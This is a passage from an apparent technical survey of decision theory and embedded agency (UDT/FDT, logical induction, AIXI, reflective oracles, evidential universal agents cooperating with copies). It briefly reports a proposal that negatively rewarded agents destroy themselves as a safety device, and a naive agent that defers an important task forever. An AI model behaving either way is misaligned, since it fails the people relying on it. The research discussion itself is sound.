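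Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that needs no graph. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and policy π, it searches for a proof of "if this program follows π, the outcome is o", and adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is to lose nothing. Because the researcher's forecast depends on the same program, there is a proof that refusing leads to this outcome, so the program refuses.

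The weakness of this approach is that in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of the game. It looks for a proof that taking the five brings x and taking the ten brings y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. This looks harmless, but with enough time to search, the agent takes the five:

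1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".
2. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. It would then get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this.
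5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

The agent eventually finds such a proof and takes the five. P is true of an agent that takes the five, so the agent has proved nothing false, and further thought would not correct it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

One repair is to look for short proofs first. In this simple game, the agent soon proves that each bill is worth its face value, and it takes the ten. But spurious proofs can also be short, and unlike legitimate proofs, they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because it associates the right path with being damaged,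 it keeps going left even if the right path is better.

Soares and Fallenstein's program searches from the best outcome down, which protects an agent reasoning about itself from spurious proofs. Such a proof could make the agent adopt a policy only if its formal system had proved that it would not adopt that policy, and adopting it would then be a contradiction. But the program can still misjudge the options of another, simpler algorithm. It also needs a halting oracle to find out that no proof exists, and it cannot handle outcomes that are only probable.

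Better prediction can hurt a UDT agent. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person cannot work out in detail what the agent will do, but knows that it is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so the person gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

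### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. Newly proved theorems arrive each day, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

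Suppose the market kept a price of 0.3 on the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell shares in this claim for one digit after another and make an average of about 0.2 per share. The price must therefore settle near 0.1 if the digits have no pattern that a trader could exploit. The algorithm thus learns sensible probabilities for facts it has not had time to calculate.

An agent's own decision can be one of these logical facts. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so if it knows its own code, it is certain of what it will do and cannot condition on any other action. With logical induction, an agent can remain uncertain about its choice and have a well-defined expectation for each option.

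This doesn't guarantee accurate expectations for actions the agent never takes. The market corrects a price only if a trader can profit from the error. A bet on the payoff from taking the ten-dollar bill must be cancelled if the agent takes the five, so if the agent always takes the five, no trader can profit by correcting the belief that the ten is worthless. AIXI can get stuck in a similar way when its prior gives too little weight to the world in which a risky action yields a high reward.

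Occasional random actions would expose the error, provided the agent cannot predict when they will happen. Demski and Garrabrant object that an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a matter of policy. In their example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee or punish a single random theft, so experiments make stealing look profitable, even though an agent that stole deliberately would never get the job.

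Combining logical induction with UDT raises a further difficulty, because nobody has a principled rule for choosing which stage of logical induction should supply the probabilities. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit values the policy of paying at $4,950. To remain updateless, it would have to keep using the same probabilities after working out that the digit is odd. But probabilities from an early stage also reflect ignorance of much useful mathematics, and those from a late stage already take the digit into account. Logical induction is also far too slow to use in a practical agent.

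### The bomb in the box

Academic philosophers have mostly been critical of FDT. Their best-known objection is a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), in which the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the other choice, she would have put nothing in the left-hand box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box, because if its decision function output that choice, the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must tell people to take the better option when they are certain what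 each option will bring.

Demski replied under MacAskill's post that UDT evaluates a policy before the agent sees the bomb, using the probabilities that define the problem. On those probabilities, taking the left-hand box saves $100 at a risk of one in a trillion trillion. This is a good bet for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars, and people accept far larger risks for less. The argument is a good reason to want to be such an agent beforehand, but a weak reason to take the left-hand box for someone who is looking at the bomb and could pay $100 instead.

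The case also depends on what the predictor simulated. If the simulated person saw an empty box, a real person who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake, and even UDT then favours the right-hand box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the person would do on seeing a bomb. In this version, FDT still favours taking the box with the bomb.

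*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) makes a similar objection with lower stakes. Someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and will never be in such a situation again, should obviously pay. An FDT agent may refuse because people who refuse receive fewer threats, but that doesn't help someone who has already received one. Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so under FDT he should have children and be miserable. A son who followed CDT would do better, as long as his father had not followed it too.

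Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory it uses. The restriction is reasonable, because someone could punish the followers of any theory. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and they admit that an informal one doesn't deal well with a game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would. An FDT agent always loses this game, while others may win. MacAskill considers success on an undefined class of problems weak evidence for FDT, especially since the two sides disagree about what counts as success in the classic cases.

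### Which function is the agent computing?

FDT works only if there is a fact about whether the predictor and the agent depend on the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that if they do, one-boxing must be right. MacAskill doubts that there is any such fact. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two machines compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, but different functions if it means the same in both countries. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct.

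Many predictors also don't work by running anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would probably treat this as a mere correlation and favour taking both boxes. If the predictor's method were gradually made more like a simulation, FDT's advice would at some point switch after a tiny change. Demski suggested accepting two-boxing in the Scots case, and argued that other theories also have problems when agents are physical programs that can prove facts about their own actions.

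MacAskill's objection matters little in practice for exact copies of a program, because they run the same code and encode their inputs and outputs in the same way. It is much more serious for two separately trained systems, or for a programmer who predicts a system's behaviour from experience. Designers would have to decide how much of the other party's behaviour the agent should treat as depending on its own decision, and FDT does not provide a number.

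Schwarz's technical objection is that there is no good model of reasoning from impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, a contradiction implies everything, including both that the box is full and that it is empty. He wonders why an FDT agent does not instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) goes further, arguing that the theory is too vague to make any real recommendations and that the recommendations its supporters attribute to it are implausible.

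### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Some critics propose ways to get some of FDT's benefits while keeping CDT. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, including characters and rules as well as acts. Defecting may then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and is somewhat vengeful. It would cooperate with its twin if it valued the twin's payoff as much as its own, and it would refuse to pay blackmailers if it hated giving in to threats. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem practically never arises.

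Much of the disagreement about the word "rational" disappears for someone writing a program, because the causal reason to build a one-boxer is also a reason to build an agent that refuses blackmail. Changing the agent's goals may be easier, but it has side effects, since a vengeful agent might also take revenge when nobody is predicting it.

The 2026 essay on commitment tries to reconcile the two sides in a similar way. It treats FDT as a theory of what an agent should bind itself to do, and leaves ordinary decision theory to determine which acts are rational. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from 2010, is similar. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain it, an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone made predictions.

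The essay also argues that people who make such a commitment now have little to fear from older predictions, because nobody has modelled their earlier selves in enough detail. But developers often keep old versions of a program, and anyone who obtains one can test how it would respond to a threat. A commitment that covers only later predictions would leave the program open to retro blackmail.

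## What goes wrong when AIXI is part of the world it models?

A program runs on a computer that people can damage or switch off. AIXI's definition leaves this out because it places the agent outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. An embedded agent is part of the world it predicts and acts in. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same kinds of parts, and has no clear boundary where its inputs and outputs begin.

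Any agent that someone builds will be embedded in the world it models. If it reasoned as AIXI does, it would make mistakes about its own hardware, its destruction, and other agents as powerful as itself.

### A damaged processor

AIXI's equation maximizes over the action at every later turn, so AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action available. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a dualistic agent can treat itself as an unchanging, indivisible atom whose policy the environment cannot alter.

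Suppose a robot has ten turns left and can overclock its processor. Overclocking earns 1 on the first turn but damages the processor, so that on each later turn the robot picks at random between an action that earns 1 and one that earns nothing. If the robot leaves the processor alone, it earns 0.9 on the first turn and then picks the action that earns 1 on each later turn.

- Overclock: 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5
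- Leave it alone: 0.9 + 9 × 1 = 9.9
- Overclock, as AIXI calculates it: 1 + 9 × 1 = 10

AIXI therefore overclocks. Its list includes a program that would give the right answer, in which the environment replaces the robot's commands with random ones after overclocking. AIXI could learn to trust such a program if overclocking damaged the robot's arm, because it would see its commands fail. But if the processor is at fault, the bad choices enter the history as ordinary actions with ordinary results. AIXI does not treat its own actions as evidence, so it has no reason to conclude that anything is wrong with it. Self-AIXI could in principle do better, since it predicts its later choices instead of assuming they will be the best ones.

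### When the percepts stop

AIXI cannot represent its destruction as the end of its own computation, but it has a partial substitute. When programs on its list stop producing percepts, the probabilities it assigns to the next percept sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the shortfall as AIXI's estimated chance of dying, and proves that AIXI behaves exactly as if it might enter a state that gives reward 0 forever. AIXI can therefore avoid death without an explicit concept of it.

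Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it can when death has a value of 0. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it becomes the best if a designer subtracts 1 from each reward. An agent that was receiving 0.8 per turn now receives −0.2, and would rather die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take any action that is certain to kill it.

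They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

AIXI also becomes too confident that it will survive. Suppose it gives equal weight to two programs that predict the same percepts, except that one has a 10% chance of stopping on each turn. The weight of the risky program falls to 26% after ten turns and to about 0.5% after fifty. This happens even if the risky program is the true one, because the only evidence for it would be the agent's death, after which the agent learns nothing. Watching other machines break down doesn't help, since both programs predict those observations equally well. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on its actual path shrinks to zero.

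The result covers only risks the agent takes. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about jumping and can keep believing that a jump would kill it. So AIXI is most overconfident about dangers it has already survived many times.

### Death or ignorance

On the other reading that Wyeth and Hutter consider, the missing probability is ignorance, so every way of sharing it out among possible futures is consistent with what the agent believes. One cautious rule is to assume the worst of them:

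V = min E_p[total reward], over all probability distributions p that fill in the missing part

Mathematicians call this quantity a Choquet integral. The difference shows in the earlier example of an agent that can take a reward of 1 every turn, or try for a reward of 2 with a one-in-two chance that the history ends first. Each turn counts half as much as the one before, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. If the history ends, the worst future consistent with those rewards still pays 1 per turn, which is worth 1 in total at the start. The value of always trying for 2 then satisfies

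V = ½ × (1 + ½V) + ½ × 1

which gives V = 4/3.

| Meaning of the missing probability | Always take 1 | Always try for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible future | 1 | 4/3 |

The agent avoids risk under one reading and takes risks under the other, but the two readings agree if 0 is one of the possible rewards and none are negative, because the worst future then gives a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case AIXI's usual value is a special case of the worst-case rule.

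The worst-case rule also removes the odd effect of subtracting 1 from every reward. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst future gives a reward of −1 forever, so the agent has no reason to want its history to end. This makes the rule more attractive than a fixed value of 0, whose effect depends on where the designer put the zero. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The worst-case rule can also be badly wrong if the agent really does die when its percepts end. In the example, it would make the agent take a fifty-fifty risk of death every turn.

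### Two agents that model each other

AIXI is uncomputable, so its list of environments includes no world that contains a second AIXI. Adding such worlds does not solve the problem, because an agent that plans with the longer list is a different agent, and its own policy may be missing from that list too.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players without this gap, who repeat a known game forever and each choose the best policy given their beliefs about the others. They showed that if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the policies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best policies for agents that are unsure which policy in the set they face.

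*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed turn, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Given these beliefs, each agent's best policy is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This policy is one of those that each agent thinks the other might follow, so both agents have a grain of truth.

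Adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks the condition. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first turn and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose that agents A and B have both just defected, and that A gives a probability of 0.1 to B playing tit-for-tat. Let mutual cooperation pay 1, mutual defection 0, and cooperating with a defector −1. A can make a peace offer by cooperating twice and continuing only if B responds. Over 100 turns, this earns −1 + 99 = 98 against tit-for-tat and −2 against the other policies, so its expected value is

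0.1 × 98 − 0.9 × 2 = 8

compared with 0 for continuing to defect. But no policy on the list ever cooperates after both players have defected, so A's best policy is missing from it.

For B to have a grain of truth about A, B's list must now include the peace offer. But if B thinks A may forgive a defection, B has more reason to defect, so its best policy may change too. That policy then has to go on A's list, which may change A's best policy again, and so on without end. The agents cannot avoid this problem by running each other's code, because A's simulation of B would contain B's simulation of A, and neither would ever finish.

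### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the endless regress with an imaginary device O. Programs may use random numbers and may consult O. For any such program M that is certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1, and any fraction p, O answers the question "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" Its answers must satisfy

- O(M, p) = 1 if P(M outputs 1) > p
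- O(M, p) = 0 if P(M outputs 1) < p

If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom at the boundary avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks O whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then outputs the opposite of O's answer. If O always answered 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would be wrong too. But if O answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is when O may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all such programs at once.

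An agent with two actions needs to ask O only one question. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, asks O whether that probability is greater than ½, and uses the answer as its action. The program can simulate a world that contains other agents of this kind without looping forever, because each of them also makes only a single call to O.

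In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both know the other's code. If the second player's choice were predictable, the first would match it, and if the first player's choice were predictable, the second would avoid it. Let s and t be the probabilities with which the first and second players choose heads. The first player's program then outputs heads with probability

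(t − (1 − t) + 1)/2 = t

and the second player's with probability 1 − s. If t were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so s would be 1. The second player would then always choose tails, so t would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value of t below ½ fails in the same way. The only consistent answers are s = t = ½, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of such a game results from some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The agents follow causal decision theory (CDT), so two copies in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma both defect.

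### What the oracle makes possible

The proof that reflective oracles exist gives no method for finding one, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave an algorithm that does so in the limit. It lists all questions and, at stage k, assigns the first k of them answer probabilities in steps of 2⁻ᵏ. It checks these for consistency by running the programs for k steps. If it cannot extend its answers consistently to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when. The resulting oracle is limit computable and weaker than a halting oracle.

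Leike and colleagues then replace AIXI's list with all environments that a program can compute with the help of one reflective oracle. Where a program might never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability, so the predictions always add up to 1. The new list contains every computable environment, the mixture over the whole list, and worlds in which other agents plan with that mixture. Such an agent, often called reflective AIXI, can therefore have a grain of truth about others like itself.

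Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no large set of policies could achieve this. John Nachbar's theorems rule it out if, among other conditions, every randomising policy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the randomising policy takes reasonably often. Some policies that use the oracle have no such counterpart. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued instead that if small random amounts change the rewards, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players of matching pennies have no reason to randomise. The oracle avoids this because the list leaves out arbitrary real-valued changes to rewards, and because the oracle can make the two values exactly equal. This reply is valid, but it makes the solution depend on exact ties, which seem unlikely in practice.

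*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) completes the proof for the case that Kalai and Lehrer studied, a known game repeated forever. The players see one another's moves and start with a prior over all policies computable with the oracle. Their play approaches that of a near-equilibrium, even if they don't know that the others are also Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next few turns end up choosing heads about half the time without being told to randomise. The paper also extends the oracle from binary digits to larger sets of actions and percepts.

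If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues show this with dogmatic priors, under which an agent expects no further reward if it departs from a particular policy. In matching pennies, one agent could repeat "heads, heads, tails" forever while the other always chose heads. The first agent would win two thirds of the rounds and the second would win the rest. Neither would ever try anything else, even though either could easily do better by changing its policy.

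Thompson sampling solves this problem, as it did for a single agent. In any computable game with any number of players, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best possible response approaches 1, even if the players start unaware that anyone else exists. Leike and colleagues proved this in 2016, and the 2025 paper gives a fuller proof. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, since the players never learn what would have happened in other situations.

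The most doubtful assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* concedes that this assumption is hard to justify for people, but suggests that it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Copies of one program could be designed to share an approximation to an oracle, but programs from rival developers would share one only if the developers agreed on it.

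*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* calls reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. The oracle also doesn't help with damaged hardware. The environments in the 2016 paper still take the agent's actions as inputs, and the agent still plans as if it will choose well on every later turn. It would therefore overclock its processor, just as AIXI does.

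### Predicting actions and percepts together

Joint AIXI is a more direct way to embed AIXI. It uses one universal distribution for both its actions and its percepts. Since the same program can explain both, the agent could treat a run of its own strange choices as evidence that its processor is damaged.

Researchers had mostly assumed that this approach would fail, without proving it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* proves it for a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, because dominance keeps the probability it gives to the rewards so far, given its actions, from shrinking towards zero. For joint AIXI, this probability does shrink to zero on some sequence of actions, so its predictions never settle on the rule that the reward equals the action.

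The distribution keeps losing probability to programs that stop, but it does not come to favour the wrong reward. Normalising corrects for this loss by dividing each probability by the total for all possible next symbols. For example, if the distribution gives 0.60 to the right reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and loses the rest, the normalised probability of the right reward is 0.60/0.61, or about 98%. With this change, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for random environments, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* describes this as unlikely.

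The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, because it is hard to prove anything useful about joint AIXI's actions, which do not come from the distribution it uses to predict them. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and it may never produce the harmful sequence, which has to be uncomputable. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and any universal predictor soon learns the resulting sequence of ones. The theorem shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, but leaves open whether joint AIXI would do badly in practice.

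### Agents that the environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and removes the boundary between agent and environment. It first has the two share memory, so that the environment can read and change the agent's code. It then has the environment carry out all the agent's computations. In this second version, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world.

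Orseau and Ring use the model to define the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. This measure combines the Legg-Hutter measure with Russell's bounded optimality, since the agent has only the time and space that the environment provides. A damaged processor is no longer a special case, because the environment can overwrite the agent's bits like any others.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* grants that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubts that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. That doubt seems fair, because if an agent can be any collection of bits and the world can rewrite them at any moment, we can prove little about what a good agent will do.

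More specific models of such agents have problems of their own. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a model by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in which an agent uses formal logic to reason about its future versions as ordinary parts of the world. With a naive design, the agent can put off an important task forever because each day's version trusts the next day's version to make sure it gets done.

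## Does a universal agent that predicts its own actions cooperate with its copies?

Reflective AIXI can predict agents as powerful as itself, but it follows causal decision theory, so it defects against its own copy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published the fullest attempt so far to build a universal agent that reasons evidentially instead. Like joint AIXI, their agent predicts its actions and percepts with a single distribution. It can cooperate with a copy, but only if it considers the other player sufficiently likely to be a copy.

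### A prior over whole universes

Where AIXI has a list of environments, the embedded agent has a list of universes. A universe λ gives a probability to every action as well as every percept, so it describes the agent together with everything around it. The agent starts with a prior weight for each universe and then repeats three steps:

1. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its current weights.
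2. It updates the weights on the action it has just taken.
3. It receives a percept and updates the weights again.

With h for the history, a for the action and e for the percept, the two updates are

After the action: w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

After the percept: w(λ | hae) = w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha) / ρ(e | ha)

Here ρ is the mixture, the weighted average of what all the universes predict. AIXI performs only the update on percepts. When the embedded agent compares actions, it predicts the result of each one with

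ρ(e | ha) = Σ w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha)

The action appears twice on the right-hand side because it can change the prediction in two ways. The term λ(e | ha) captures any causal influence the action has within a given universe, and w(λ | ha) captures the evidence it provides about which universe the agent is in.

The evidential route can work alone. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, the agent takes action A with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a good percept with probability 0.9. In the other, both probabilities are 0.1. The action has no effect on the percept in either universe, but taking A raises the weight of the better universe from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent therefore expects a good percept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that updated only on percepts would expect a good percept with probability 0.5 whichever action it took.

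The agent plans all its future actions in this way, which makes it an action-evidential agent. Its mixture must therefore give every action a positive probability after every history. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. The condition is easy to meet, for example by including in the mixture one universe where everything happens at random.

### Playing against a possible copy

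In the main example, two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A player always earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and earns 2 more if the other player cooperates. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to build a reputation. It considers only deterministic policies. Its prior gives probability α to the other player having exactly the same policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other player's policy being drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

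Let c be the agent's current probability that the other player is a copy. Cooperating instead of defecting raises by c the probability that the other player cooperates, because a copy would make the same choice and an independent player would not be affected. This increase adds 2c to the agent's expected payoff, while the act of cooperating subtracts 1, so the agent cooperates when c is above 1/2. The result agrees with Lewis's threshold of 3/4 for average reliability. An independent player matches the agent half the time on average, so at c = 1/2 the overall rate of matching is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

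The agent learns about c from the record of play. After several rounds in which both players defected,

c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

where m is the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in all those rounds. A copy was bound to match the agent, while an independent player would have done so only with probability m.

Suppose α is 0.1 and 5% of the prior over policies is on those that never stop defecting against a defector. Suppose also that, in each round, half of the other policies that have only defected so far cooperate for the first time.

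| Mutual defections so far | m | c | Gain from cooperating, 2c − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | +0.01 |

Two identical agents with this prior defect for four rounds and cooperate in the fifth. Every further match raises c, so they keep cooperating. Since m never falls below 0.05, they start cooperating only if α is above 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. With α = 0.04, for example, they defect forever.

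The agent would also try cooperating in the fifth round against a stranger who always defects. It would lose only 1 by this mistake, because it would see that the moves did not match, rule out that the stranger is a copy, and defect from then on. An agent that has proof from the start that it faces an exact copy has c = 1 and cooperates at once.

### Why short programs favour similar agents

The prior probability of facing a copy therefore matters a great deal. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a high one, because a program for a universe with two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once. They measure this with the degree of functional similarity between a policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents:

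S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

w(π, ν) is the weight of the universe made up of π and ν. w(π) is the total weight of all universes with that policy, and w(ν) is the total for that environment. If the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are independent, S is 0 for every pair. Under a universal prior, S is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the policy and the environment together. If each takes 1,000 bits alone and the two take 1,010 together, S is about 990, give or take a constant.

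They prove that every universal prior is coupled, meaning that the agent's own policy is informative about its environment. This holds for any reference machine and any way of encoding programs, and the similarity between a policy and an environment can be arbitrarily high. The proof uses policies and environments that rely on the same long subroutine, so a program for the whole universe needs to include it only once. A more general version covers other programs with a shared part, provided that an observer could work out what the part does from either program's behaviour.

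Coupling can also help with prediction. Meulemans and colleagues compare the coupled mixture with one that gives policies and environments the same weights but treats them as independent. If universes occur as often as the coupled prior implies, the coupled mixture predicts at least as well on average.

The theorem shows that some policies and environments are strongly coupled, but it does not establish that universal agents cooperate. A particular agent may still give too little weight to the possibility that it is facing a copy. Some coupled priors even lead to exactly the same predictions as independent ones.

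The argument from Occam's razor has a similar gap. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of the same complexity, and Meulemans and colleagues take this as a reason for a large α. But the hypothesis that the other player is a copy also competes with hypotheses about much simpler opponents. Suppose "the other player runs the same program" takes 10 bits and "the other player always defects" takes 5. Then α is about 0.001 while m never falls below about 0.03, so the agents defect forever. A different reference machine can easily reverse this five-bit difference, and the agents could then learn to cooperate.

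### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player could raise its payoff by 1 by defecting while the other kept cooperating. This reasoning assumes that one player can change its action while its copy's stays the same, so Meulemans and colleagues propose two replacements for Nash equilibrium.

A subjective embedded equilibrium has two conditions:

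- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, with each action treated as evidence about the other players.
- Each agent's beliefs correctly predict what actually happens when everyone follows their policies.

Suppose each twin gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, where ε is tiny. If a twin defects, it is sure the other does too, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both cooperate, as both expected, and this remains true as ε shrinks to zero. But if each twin had given the probability ε to defecting while the other cooperates, it would expect 3 from defecting, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. Under both beliefs, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so no amount of cooperation could show which belief was right.

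An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom. All the players share one probability distribution over how their policies might depend on one another. This distribution could reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to run the same program in every player. When an agent considers an action that it would never take, it uses the distribution to predict what the others would do.

| Equilibrium | What a player expects of the others if it deviates | Can twins cooperate in a single round? |
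|---|---|---|
| Nash | They keep their present policies | No |
| Correlated | They keep following their own private signals | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever the player's own beliefs imply | Yes, with suitable beliefs |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared distribution implies | Yes, if it treats them as copies |

Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under a distribution that treats the players as independent. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria don't match any embedded equilibrium.

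The convergence theorem applies to players who repeat a known game forever and see every move. Each player needs a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, which here must cover its own policy as well as its surroundings. If both conditions hold, then for any ε there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, every player best-responds to beliefs within ε of the truth. If the players also share the same mixture, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. When players treat one another's policies as independent, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibrium.

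In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the grain of truth is easy to check because "defect four times, then cooperate" is one of the policies on the list. However, the theorem does not imply cooperation, since agents that begin with α = 0.04 also converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which both defect.

The guarantee is much weaker when the players do not know the game. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. These are dogmatic beliefs like those that can trap AIXI. An embedded agent can also acquire them by treating any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

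### The reflective universal inductor

These results apply to universal agents only if the list of universes includes ones whose inhabitants plan with a mixture over that same list. A reflective oracle makes this possible. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a mixture ρ over programs that can consult ρ itself.

A program does this by querying an idealised device about whether ρ gives the next bit b a probability greater than p after a history h. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random if the probability is exactly p. A program can find the probability to within a thousandth in ten queries by halving the range each time. Two agents that predict each other look up their predictions in ρ, so neither has to simulate the other simulating it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent ρ exists for every universal prior of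 the usual kind.

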